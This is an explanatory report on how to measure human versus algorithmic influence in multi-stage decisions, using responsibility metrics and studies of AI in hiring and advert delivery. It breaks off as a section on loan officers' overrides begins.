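Adding reviewers helps less when their biases are similar. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models panels whose members each have a lasting bias and some random inconsistency. If the members' biases have a correlation of ρ, k members remove as much bias as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones would. Twelve similarly trained reviewers with a correlation of 0.9 therefore remove only as much bias as about 1.1 independent reviewers. The panel's random inconsistency still falls to 0.29 of one member's, so its judgments are more consistent than a single reviewer's but almost as biased.

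The effect of a final decision-maker also depends on who sat at the earlier stages. In one of Arbuzov's simulations, applicants pass two panels of eight, and then either a fresh panel of eight or a single executive makes the last cut. The simulation measures the spread across firms in one group's share of hires. When panel members' biases are independent, the spread is 8.4 percentage points with a fresh panel and 13.9 with an executive. When the biases have a correlation of 0.8, the spread is smaller with the executive (15.0 points against 17.5), but fewer hires succeed (83.9% against 85.9%). Arbuzov chose these correlations rather than estimating them from real panels. The simulated judges never see one another's scores, so the model covers shared bias but not deference to a machine.

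A reviewer can herself wrongly assume that the AI's evidence is independent of her own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. Suppose a blood test multiplies the odds of a disease by four, and both a doctor and an AI system rely on it. If the odds were even before the test, the doctor should now be 80% sure. If she treats the AI's answer as new evidence, she counts the test twice, multiplying the odds by sixteen, and becomes 94% sure. In their model, when the human and the AI share a moderate amount of information, advice from a weak AI worsens the decisions of someone who makes this mistake. When they share most of their information, either the human or the AI should decide alone.

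The direct way to find out whether late checks catch early errors is to track each early error through to the final answer. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) did this for a two-stage computer vision system that locates answers on dashboards. The first stage was wrong in 38 cases, and the system still got 14 of them right, a rescue rate of 37%. The first stage was right in 376 other cases, and the system got 150 of those wrong. Only 24 of its 174 final errors had therefore started with a first-stage mistake. An auditor needs both the rescue rate and this share, because a late stage can be poor at catching early errors even when they account for few of the final ones. In that case, the rescue rate alone would overstate the case for fixing the first stage. No people took part in this test, so it illustrates the method but doesn't estimate how many errors human reviewers catch.

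### Counting how far each stage narrows the field

How far the field has narrowed before a person looks is a simple measure of how much has already been settled. Suppose software cuts 1,000 applicants to 50, a recruiter cuts those to 5, and a manager hires one. By head count, the software removed 950 of the 999 people who were not hired, or 95%. But a head count understates the recruiter's contribution, which was less than 5% of the removals even though it cut the remaining applicants by 90%.

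Information theory measures reductions in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. The narrowing at each stage is log₂(number before ÷ number after):

- software, 1,000 to 50: log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits
- recruiter, 50 to 5: log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits
- manager, 5 to 1: log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits

The total is about 10 bits, of which the software supplied 43%. That is the largest share, though less dominant than 95%.

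The formula uses only the number of people before and after a stage. An employer that picked 50 of the 1,000 applicants by lottery would therefore also score 4.3 bits, although a lottery uses no information about who can do the job. Removing 950 applicants who lack a licence the job requires would score 4.3 bits too, even though the manager would have hired the same person without that stage. Narrowing measures how much choice is left for the next stage. To judge how a stage affected the quality of the result, an analyst has to know something about both the people it kept and the people it removed.

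Amin and colleagues meet this objection by defining the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could achieve by using it. Under log loss, a common way of scoring probability forecasts, this value equals the number of bits that the information provides about the truth. The result of a lottery, for example, provides zero bits about whether an applicant can do the job.

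### The human share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer measure human causal responsibility with a ratio:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action and Y is the AI's output. In the general formula, Y also includes the data the AI gathered and its analysis. H(Z), the entropy of Z, measures in bits how uncertain an observer would be about the action before learning anything about the case. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the AI's output. The human share is 0 if the output is always enough to predict the action with certainty, and 1 if it doesn't help predict the action at all.

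Suppose an AI flags half of all cases for acceptance, and the reviewer rejects 5% of the flagged cases and accepts 5% of the others. Half of all cases still end in acceptance, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the observer knows the AI's output, the remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29 bits. The human share is therefore 0.29. The reviewer changed only 5% of the decisions, so the share doesn't measure the fraction she determined. It is larger because entropy rises steeply when departures are rare. A reviewer who departs from the AI in 1% of cases has a share of 0.08, and one who departs in 20% has a share of 0.72.

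Douer and Meyer applied the ratio to a weapon that detects objects and classifies them as targets or not, while an operator with separate information makes the final choice. The result depended mainly on how well the machine and the operator could each tell targets from other objects. They measured this ability as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings for targets and for non-targets. When the machine's ability was more than twice the operator's, the human share was below 20%, and when it was more than three times the operator's, the share was close to zero. When the two were equal, the share was 40 to 60% if both were good at the task and 60 to 80% if both were poor, because poor advice is less worth following.

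The operator in this model could overrule the machine every time. Her share fell because a sensible person follows advice that is much better than her own judgement. A low share therefore doesn't prove that a system is bad, and an army could raise the share by buying worse software. The share also rose when the operator and the designers disagreed about how bad each error was. With a machine three times as able as the operator, her share was below 10% when their thresholds for attack were similar, and 40 to 50% when the thresholds differed more than tenfold.

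One result relevant to the dispute about execution is that a weapon that fires only if the operator approves received the same score as one that fires unless the operator objects, because the operator's choice determines the action in both designs. But the model does not account for time. If the operator has ten seconds and is too busy with something else to respond, the second weapon fires and the first does not.

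The calculations also assume what Douer and Meyer call a best case, in which the operator is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and sees evidence unrelated to the machine's. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares the theory with real behaviour in two laboratory experiments with a simple decision-support system. Douer and Meyer have reported that the model could predict how much responsibility users actually take on in a first empirical test, though participants in a laboratory do not have a queue of real cases or a superior to answer to.

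### The reviewer who tosses a coin

The ratio is seriously flawed unless we assume a rational reviewer. If a reviewer ignores both the AI and the case and tosses a coin, the AI's output does not help predict her action, so H(Z|Y) equals H(Z) and she scores 1, full human responsibility. That score is right in one sense, because the coin she chose to toss determined the result, but it isn't what people mean when they ask for meaningful human involvement. A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the AI proposes scores 0, because the AI's output predicts her actions perfectly.

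Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, offer a measure without this flaw. They calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the AI's predictions alone, then how well it could do with both the predictions and the human's decisions. The difference is what the human's decisions add. Decisions made by flipping a coin add nothing, because an ideal decision-maker would ignore them.

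The table compares the two measures for five reviewers. We assume that the AI flags half the cases, judges 90% of all cases correctly, and makes as many false positives as false negatives. We also assume that each reviewer overrides equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases.

| Reviewer | Human share (Douer and Meyer) | Final decisions that are right | Gain from the human's decisions (Guo and colleagues) |
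|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Overrides 5% of cases, always rightly | 0.29 | 95% | 5 points |
| Overrides 5% of cases, always wrongly | 0.29 | 85% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 10% | 0 |

The second and third reviewers have the same human share, although one halves the errors and the other increases them by half. The last column does not distinguish the harmful reviewers from the one who accepts everything, so an auditor also needs the accuracy figures.

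The measure that Guo and colleagues propose also requires the correct answer for each case, or a good estimate of it. They demonstrated the measure on chest X-rays and deepfake videos, where later evidence or careful labelling can supply that answer. A lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so it can learn whether overriding a refusal was wise but not whether overriding an approval was.

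### Judging a single past decision

All these measures describe averages over many cases, but an inquiry usually concerns a single case. In 2011 the bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Fraud detection systems also raise many false alarms, so Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring such a warning. They propose two measures that apply to a single event.

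A person's contribution to the information is measured by comparing three beliefs: what she should have concluded from the system's evidence alone, from her own evidence alone, and from both. The closer the combined belief is to the one based on the system's evidence alone, the smaller her contribution. Suppose the system's evidence alone would make an officer 90% sure that a building is a weapons store, and her own evidence alone would make her only 30% sure. If the two sources are independent and the odds were even to begin with, she should end up 79% sure. That is much closer to 90% than to 30%, and her contribution by this measure is about 0.23.

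Their other measure scores how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. It equals e^(U − U*), where U is the expected value of the action she chose and U* is that of the best action open to her. The best action scores 1, and an action one unit worse scores 0.37. Unlike the human share, this score is lower when a person's coin toss leads to a bad choice. But the score depends on the units. If an analyst counts in tenths of a unit, the same action is ten units worse and scores almost zero. Anyone who uses the formula in an inquiry should therefore fix the scale before looking at the case.

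### When everyone holds a veto

Computer scientists who study causation score a single event differently. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) define an action's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change before the outcome depended on that action. If a candidate wins by eleven votes to none, no single vote was decisive. But if five of the other voters had switched, the result would have been six to five and each remaining vote would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a six-to-five win, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that this roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

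Suppose an air strike needs the approval of an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, and all three approve it. Any one of them could have stopped it, so the strike depended on each approval without anything else having to change. This makes k equal to 0 for each of them, and all three have full responsibility. If ten people each had a veto and all approved, all ten would be fully responsible.

This is defensible, because the scores are not shares and need not add up to one. It also handles the problem of many hands well, since nobody's responsibility shrinks when the army adds another signature. But it can't show which stage matters most. The analyst who had three minutes and the lawyer who had a day receive the same score, although the lawyer was far more likely to notice the mistake.

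*Responsibility and Blame* accounts for differences in knowledge with a separate measure, degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person could have expected to bear given what they believed before acting. In a firing squad of ten, where one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the person with the bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In the air strike, an analyst who thought there was a 30% chance that the building was full of civilians would have a degree of blame of 0.3 for their deaths, while a commander who thought the chance was 1% would have 0.01. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what a person should have believed, as with a doctor who never checked a drug's known side effects. They leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, which a moral judgement would need.

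*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that 1/(k + 1) considers only the smallest group that could have changed the result. Suppose a strike stops only if the commander and at least one of two analysts object. The smallest group that can stop it has two members, so each of the three people scores 1/2, even though no group can stop it without the commander. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result. It considers every order in which people could join a group and credits the person who makes the group able to change the outcome. This gives the commander 2/3 and each analyst 1/6. With three vetoes, though, everyone again ties, at 1/3.

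Douer and Meyer see a more general limit in the 1/(k + 1) formula. It assumes that everyone's actions are already known, but a designer has to plan for many cases that have not happened yet. Three people may have the same formal power to veto strikes, while one refuses a tenth of all strikes and the others refuse none.

### Changing one stage at a time

The most direct test of a stage's influence is to change how it works, keep everything else the same, and compare the outcomes. This works whether people or machines do the other stages, and it doesn't count a stage as influential just because its output is unpredictable. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) uses this design to compare screening résumés by matching words with screening them by comparing meanings. Both methods screen the same artificial applicants, with thresholds set so that they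 accept similar numbers. Any difference in who gets through should come from the method. Because the applicants are artificial, the experimenters know who is qualified, which a real employer does not.

Keeping "everything else the same" can mean holding the later decisions fixed, or keeping the same recruiters and letting them react to the new list. The résumé test isolates the screening method by leaving out recruiters' behaviour. But if recruiters trust one system more than the other, the effect on hiring could be quite different. Albright's study of Kentucky judges came closer to measuring the whole effect, because the state added recommendations to scores that judges could already see, and the judges were free to respond.

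A stage's influence also depends on how well the other stages work. In the chain where 32% of good applicants survive, perfecting the recruiter adds 8 percentage points. If the search is already perfect, perfecting the recruiter adds 16 points, from 64% to 80%. Once one stage catches every false positive, improving the others can't reduce false positives further. A test therefore measures a stage's contribution to one particular chain, and an employer that replaces its search software should test its recruiters again.

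For the same reason, the stages' separate effects do not sum to their combined effect. Perfecting each of the three stages alone adds 32, 8 and 8 points, a total of 48, but perfecting all three together adds 68. The Shapley value can divide the 68 points among the stages by averaging each stage's contribution over every order in which the employer might make the improvements. This credits about 41 points to the search and about 14 each to the ranking and the recruiter. The division is useful here because the stages differ in how many good people they lose.

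Such a test requires records. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. The service has seven stages between receiving a vacancy and sending candidates to the employer. An analyst chooses the search keywords at the third stage and makes the final selection at the sixth, but neither choice is documented. The agency also cannot see how its platform matches and ranks people. An auditor therefore cannot rerun an old search with different keywords, or tell whether a candidate is missing because of the analyst's keywords or because of the platform.

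Measuring at only one point can mislead even when the records are good. Dutta and Kanungo (2026), in *Governing Demographic Bias Across AI Retrieval Systems*, measured racial bias at three successive stages of a retrieval system in a law enforcement setting: representation (putting the records into a form that software can compare), retrieval of matches, and ranking. They found different amounts of bias at different stages and concluded that auditing the system only as a whole is not enough.

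Their result is a good reason to measure at every stage, but these measurements alone don't show which stage caused the bias, because each stage works from the results of the stages before it. Suppose a search finds 60% of qualified men and 45% of qualified women, and the ranking then keeps half of each group. Women's chances are three-quarters of men's after the search and remain so after the ranking, although the ranking treated both groups alike. To find out what the ranking adds, an auditor has to give it a pool that the search has not skewed, which is again a one-stage test.

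Biases can also cancel out. If the ranking instead keeps 40% of the men and 53% of the women, 24% of each group gets through, and an audit of the final list shows no gap between them. If the employer then fixed only the search, so that it found 60% of both groups, 24% of qualified men and 32% of qualified women would get through. In language models that look up documents before they answer, a skewed selection of documents can similarly carry over into the model's decisions. *Fair RAG* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting the selection and the answers together.

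## How much of a hiring decision is settled before a recruiter looks

Researchers have come closest to changing one stage at a time, with real jobs at stake, in hiring. They have altered which applicants get an interview and who conducts it, then counted the job offers that followed. For other stages, such as delivering job adverts, they have measured who sees what but not who gets a job.

### How many people each stage removes

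An employer could begin to measure how much its software settles by counting the people who enter and leave each stage of hiring. Few employers publish such counts, and some could not produce them. *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022. But the agency kept no record of the people its searches left out and did not systematically track what happened after it sent an employer a shortlist.

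The available counts come from particular firms and differ enormously. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms recruiting for jobs similar to data entry and call-centre work. About 690,000 people applied and managers hired nearly 94,000, or about one in seven. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied applications for software engineering jobs at one large company. An algorithm selected about 800 of roughly 40,000 applications, and that 2% accounted for about 30% of the company's hires from that pool.

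Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring measure different things. Cowgill cites a 2012 newspaper estimate that the share of large companies with résumé-filtering technology was "in the high 90% range", which probably included simple keyword filters. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* cites a 2023 finding that more than half of US companies were investing in AI recruiting tools. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. These figures are too old to describe hiring in late 2026, and AI has since spread to later stages. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms as widely used to assess recorded interview answers.

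Automatic rejection is a final decision for the person turned down, but research has not yet shown that software can safely make final hiring decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) examined 40 representative works on recruitment AI and found none that established this.

### Who sees the advert

Some people never get the chance to apply for a job because the advert doesn't reach them. An employer can tell Facebook to show a job advert to all adults in a city, but Facebook still chooses which of them see it, through an auction among advertisers. In that auction, an advert's value for a particular user is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the advert's quality (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*).

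Suppose the bid is $10 per click, and the platform estimates that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Ignoring quality, the advert is worth 20 cents for each man and 10 cents for each woman. If a rival advert is worth 15 cents for both, the job advert wins every auction for the men and loses every auction for the women. A difference of one percentage point in estimated click rates therefore means that only men see the job advert, even though the employer didn't ask to exclude women.

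Researchers have known about such skews for years. *Applied and Filtered* recounts that in 2019 Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that adverts for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men, even though the targeting was gender-neutral. Later auditors ran pairs of adverts to the same audience at the same time, to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's. In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness found that 79% of the people who saw an advert for pre-school jobs were women, according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. The same article reports that the Dutch human rights institute ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, calling the system indirect discrimination by sex. Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights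 watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Meta already had a partial remedy, a system that adjusts bids while an advert is running to bring its audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Meta built the system for housing adverts under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, and later extended it voluntarily to jobs and credit. The settlement's measure is based on impressions, the number of times an advert appears on a screen. If women account for half the eligible impressions but 60% of the advert's actual impressions, the "variance" is 0.1, because a tenth of the advert's impressions would have to shift from women to men to match the eligible mix.

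Impressions can be balanced between groups even when the number of people reached is not. If a hundred men see an advert once and fifty women see it twice, the impressions are equal, but half as many women know about the job. Imana and colleagues ran the same real adverts with and without Meta's system, and found that it reduced the variance but reached fewer different people for the same money. Their alternative, which splits the advertiser's budget between groups, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss of reach therefore came from how Meta designed the remedy, and fairness did not require it.

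These audits show that delivery software determines who sees a job advert, and that changing the software changes the audience. They don't follow anyone from advert to job offer, so they don't measure how much this affects who is hired. A woman who misses one advert may find the same vacancy on a job site, and some people who see the advert would never apply.

### The people a search leaves out

When recruiters search for candidates themselves, their search terms shape the pool of candidates, as an advert otherwise would. The platform that the Barcelona agency's analysts searched had filters for age and gender.

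The agency's overall results looked fair because outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but they differed within salary bands. For mid-salary jobs, analysts shortlisted women at 79% of the rate for men, just below the 80% that US regulators use as a warning sign. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the records at all, so analysts could not have corrected their absence by reading profiles more carefully.

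*Applied and Filtered* had no data on candidates' skills or experience, so it could not compare equally qualified people. It also could not separate the platform's effect from the analyst's. The gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of a single year could have given a very different impression.

### Which résumés get an interview

Cowgill's experiment comes much closer to measuring influence. The company trained an algorithm on four years of its own applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The algorithm scored every new application and flagged those with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer. The company chose half of the flagged applicants at random and guaranteed them an interview. Its human screeners reviewed the other half as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

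About half of the flagged applicants would have got an interview anyway, and about a fifth withdrew. The screeners would have rejected the remaining 30%, so the guarantee made a difference to them. Of this group, 37% passed the interview and received an offer. On those figures, the algorithm gave roughly 120 people (30% of 400) an interview they would otherwise have missed, and about 44 of them received an offer.

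These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview than people whom both the algorithm and the screeners had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they also wrote 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more code, though lines of code are a crude measure of an engineer. Many lacked the usual credentials, such as a degree from an elite university, a referral or previous experience.

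This is strong evidence that screening changes who gets hired, because the later stages stayed the same. But it comes from an unpublished draft covering one occupation at one company. The company also made an offer to everyone who passed, so the extra recruits didn't displace other candidates, whereas with a single vacancy they would have.

The algorithm could advance applicants but not reject them, since those with low scores still went to a human screener. The experiment supports using software to find people whom recruiters overlook, but it did not test what happens when employers discard low-scoring applications unread, as the plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold* allege they do.

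### What a fairer order changes

Reordering a list is a milder intervention than removing people from it. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested the effect of reordering with 1,079 online workers who acted as employers. Each saw three lists of ten real profiles from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and picked four from each list in order of preference. The original lists each had seven men and three women, with most of the women near the bottom. Some participants saw versions with the genders swapped, but the figures below come from the original lists.

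The participants saw the names in TaskRabbit's order, in random order, or in a "fair" order. The fair method fills the list from the top with the highest-scoring person available, unless one group has fallen below its set share. LinkedIn had tried the same method on its own data, but it measured business results instead of who got the work.

| Job | Women among first choices: TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair order | Women among all four choices: TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair order |
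|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving furniture | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The order of candidates strongly affected who was chosen first, but had much less effect on who was among the four chosen. For moving furniture, the fair order raised women's share of first choices by 17 percentage points but their share of all four choices by only 5. Ranking therefore matters most when an employer wants one person, and much less when the employer takes several from a short list.

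For every job, random order produced at least half of the fair order's gain in first choices. Much of the fair order's benefit therefore came from no longer placing women near the bottom, and less came from actively moving them up.

All ten profiles fitted on one screen, so participants did not miss the women by failing to scroll. In the Expedia data that Ursu studied, position affected which hotels people looked at but not which of those they booked. Here, position seems to have affected the choice itself, possibly because participants were told that the algorithm used information they couldn't see. A fair order helped women less when their profiles showed much less experience than the men's. In one set where the women had completed far fewer jobs than the men, their share of first choices for moving furniture rose only from 4.8% to 12.3%.

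These participants were not real employers, and each earned less than a dollar for about six minutes' work. Some said they chose men for one job and women for another to balance their selections overall, which an employer with one vacancy could not do.

### When AI asks the questions and people decide

A recruiter who makes every decision still depends on information that someone else gathered. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The study covered 70,884 applications for 48 postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). After an initial screen, the firm randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a person, by an AI voice agent, or by whichever of the two they chose. In all three groups, human recruiters then assessed the interview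 and a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

Interviews led by AI resulted in 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. According to the study's abstract, quoted in *AI-led job interviews* (2025) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, 18% more applicants started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. Those last two increases are almost equal, so the share of new recruits who stayed hardly changed.

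In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the gain to consistency. Human interviewers vary in what they ask, so their interviews differ in ways that don't reflect differences between the applicants. The AI followed a steadier structure while still adapting to each answer, and its interviews contained more information relevant to hiring.

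This result fits none of the four views neatly. The AI didn't rank or recommend anyone, and a person made every decision, but changing who gathered the information changed who got a job. In Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's terms, the firm automated information acquisition and left action selection to people.

The recruiters also gave more weight to the standardised test after an AI interview than after a human one. Automating the interview therefore changed how recruiters made the hiring decision, which was not automated, and part of the 12% may have come from that change.

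eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that about 7% of the AI interviews had technical glitches and that recruiters took roughly twice as long to review the notes. Still, nearly four in five applicants given a choice picked the AI. A firm with thousands of similar jobs to fill may be able to hire everyone who does well, but if it had a fixed number of jobs, an extra offer to one applicant would mean one fewer for someone else.

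### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people who see an AI's recommendations would correct its racial bias. They recruited 575 people in the United States, most with little or no hiring experience, and obtained usable data from 528. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the fifth had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, revealing which group they favoured.

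For well-paid jobs, participants favoured White candidates 49% of the time when they had no AI recommendations. One version of the simulated AI had a moderate bias, which the researchers set by running résumés through three real language models. This version favoured White candidates 74% of the time, and participants who saw its recommendations did so 75% of the time. Participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time when the simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-White candidates.

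People who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to some extent. In this group, recommendations that favoured only the non-White candidates for well-paid jobs reduced the preference for White candidates by about 45%. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

The design probably exaggerates how far people would follow bad advice. The four serious candidates were equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a weaker candidate. A participant who ignored a much better applicant because of a recommendation would be stronger evidence of automation bias. But recruiters often face many similar résumés, and a small bias in how they break ties can add up over hundreds of vacancies.

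In Cowgill's experiment, professional screeners also moved towards the algorithm's choice. They agreed with it on 60% of flagged applicants when they did not know its choice and on 85% when they did, excluding people who withdrew. Agreement was easy in the second case because the interview would go ahead whatever they answered. It was also mostly sensible, because the screeners' own ratings had some power to predict who would pass the interview, but none once the algorithm's score was taken into account.

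Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI gives people less reason to pay attention, so a very accurate system can lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, and those with the better AI judged them less accurately than those with the weaker one. An employer that buys better software may therefore lose some of the checking it expected from recruiters.

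### What happens when managers overrule the score

Hoffman and colleagues found a case in which disagreeing with recommendations made things worse, even though encouraging disagreement is the natural remedy when reviewers follow recommendations too readily. The 15 firms in their study introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. The firms' 555 hiring managers saw the ratings but could generally hire whom they liked. The test's algorithm was built from earlier workers' results and was much simpler than the systems employers can buy now.

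Staff turnover was the firms' main worry, since the median recruit left after 99 days and training could take weeks. People hired after testing began stayed about 15% longer than those hired before. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, which makes it easier to separate its effect from that of a good or bad year.

*Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (NBER, 2016) counted an override whenever a manager hired an applicant the test rated yellow while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a green or yellow one did. Managers who overrode the test more often ended up with worse recruits: an increase of one standard deviation in the override rate went with a 5% shorter stay in the job. If managers had overruled the test because they noticed something it missed, those who did so more often should have ended up with better recruits.

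Some applicants whom managers passed over later got jobs at the same firm. The green applicants among them stayed about 8% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, and 24% longer than the red ones. This is a useful check because it compares the people the manager chose between.

Overrides were not randomly assigned, so managers who made more of them may have faced harder vacancies or weaker applicants in ways the data did not capture. Managers might also have chosen people who would leave sooner but work better, though there was no sign of this trade-off where the firms measured output per hour. The published version of the study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) is a little more cautious and refers to managers who "appear to" hire against the test.

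The overrides affected outcomes, so these managers had real influence as well as formal authority. An employer that wants meaningful human review has to find out which managers' overrides improve on the score, and for which applicants, rather than just aim for more overrides.

### Bias in a score and a change in who is hired

Much of the public concern about hiring software rests on a different kind of study, in which researchers give a model résumés that are identical except for the name. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found significant racial and gender discrimination in such a simulation, especially against Black men. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that the models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases. VoxDev describes another experiment, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

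These studies show that the models treat equal applicants unequally, which is a serious fault in itself. Whether this keeps anyone from getting a job depends on whether employers use the model in this way, whether the difference in scores is large enough to push someone below the cut-off, and what would have happened without the model. Applicants may face discrimination without the model too. In a 2004 experiment, human employers called back applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names.

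Cowgill makes the formal point that an algorithm can penalise a group and still help it, if the people it replaces penalised the group more. Suppose recruiters interview 30% of graduates from famous universities and 10% of equally able graduates from other universities. An algorithm that selects 30% and 20% for interviews is still unfair to the second group, but it doubles their chances. An auditor who didn't compare the algorithm with the recruiters would report the unfairness but miss this improvement.

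Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found a similar effect for gender in a field experiment. Evaluators who saw only the applications rated women lower than men, but adding the applicants' AI scores closed the gap. More women also completed their applications when they expected AI to assess them. The researchers calculated that using AI would reduce diversity only if the AI were substantially biased against women.

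The evidence that a task meets the stricter test of changing who gets a real job is best for screening and interviewing, where random assignment at one stage led to different offers. Overrides were also associated with different results in real jobs, but without random assignment. The evidence on ranking and recommendation comes mostly from experiments in which no real job was at stake. Researchers have shown unequal exposure in advert delivery and sourcing but have not tracked whether it affects who is hired.

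That ordering partly reflects which stages are easiest to test. An employer can choose at random who gets an interview and find out a month later who received an offer. Testing sourcing in the same way would require following people who never knew about the vacancy.

### When many employers use the same screen

All of these studies cover one employer, or several that hire separately. An applicant rejected by one employer can usually try another, and the second chance helps most when the second employer judges applicants differently.

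Suppose ten employers each interview 30% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that a qualified person gets no interview from any of them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten use one system that gives each person the same result everywhere, the chance is 70%. The employers conduct the same number of interviews in both cases, but with the shared system 30% of the applicants get ten interviews each and the rest get none. If five employers share a system and the other five judge independently, the chance of no interview is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

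An audit of any one employer would miss this, because each still interviews 30% of applicants. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues, proposes detecting it by dividing the share of people whom every system rejects by the share expected if the systems were independent. In the example with one shared system, the ratio is about 25 (70% divided by 2.8%). In the paper's tests, which did not use hiring data, models trained on the same data tended to fail the same people.

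Employers can lose as well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire in turn from the same pool. It shows that each firm may do better by switching to a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own recruiters, but the firms together may hire worse people once all have switched. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, no firm makes a separate assessment that could catch the mistake.

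The calculation with ten identical results is an extreme case. Employers that buy from the same vendor can choose different settings, and an applicant's score for a nursing job need not match their score for an accounting job. Human recruiters also share mistakes, such as distrusting anyone with a career gap. The important question is how much more alike shared software makes employers' rejections, and only a vendor that can link one person's applications across its customers is well placed to measure this. The allegations in *Mobley v. Workday* have drawn attention to long series of rejections by different employers, but such a series could also have happened without shared software.

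Cowgill's results suggest that the benefits of screening software might shrink as more employers adopt it. Candidates whom only the algorithm had chosen were 12% less likely to show evidence of a competing offer when negotiating their pay. They may have been easier to recruit partly because other employers had overlooked them, and that advantage would probably fade if those employers bought the same algorithm.

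Human screeners were inconsistent, so they occasionally interviewed the sort of person they usually rejected, and some of those people did well. The algorithm could be trained to correct the screeners' mistakes only because its data included such cases. Software that applies the same standard to every applicant stops producing them. An employer can replace them by interviewing a small random sample of applicants who score below the cut-off. This also gives people whom the same software has rejected elsewhere a chance that does not depend on their score.

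## Whether loan officers' overrides change credit outcomes

Lenders can see which of their borrowers repay, so researchers can check whether loan officers' overrides improve on the software's decisions. The results vary a good deal, depending on what the officers know and what they gain by approving a loan.

### From first inquiry to final approval

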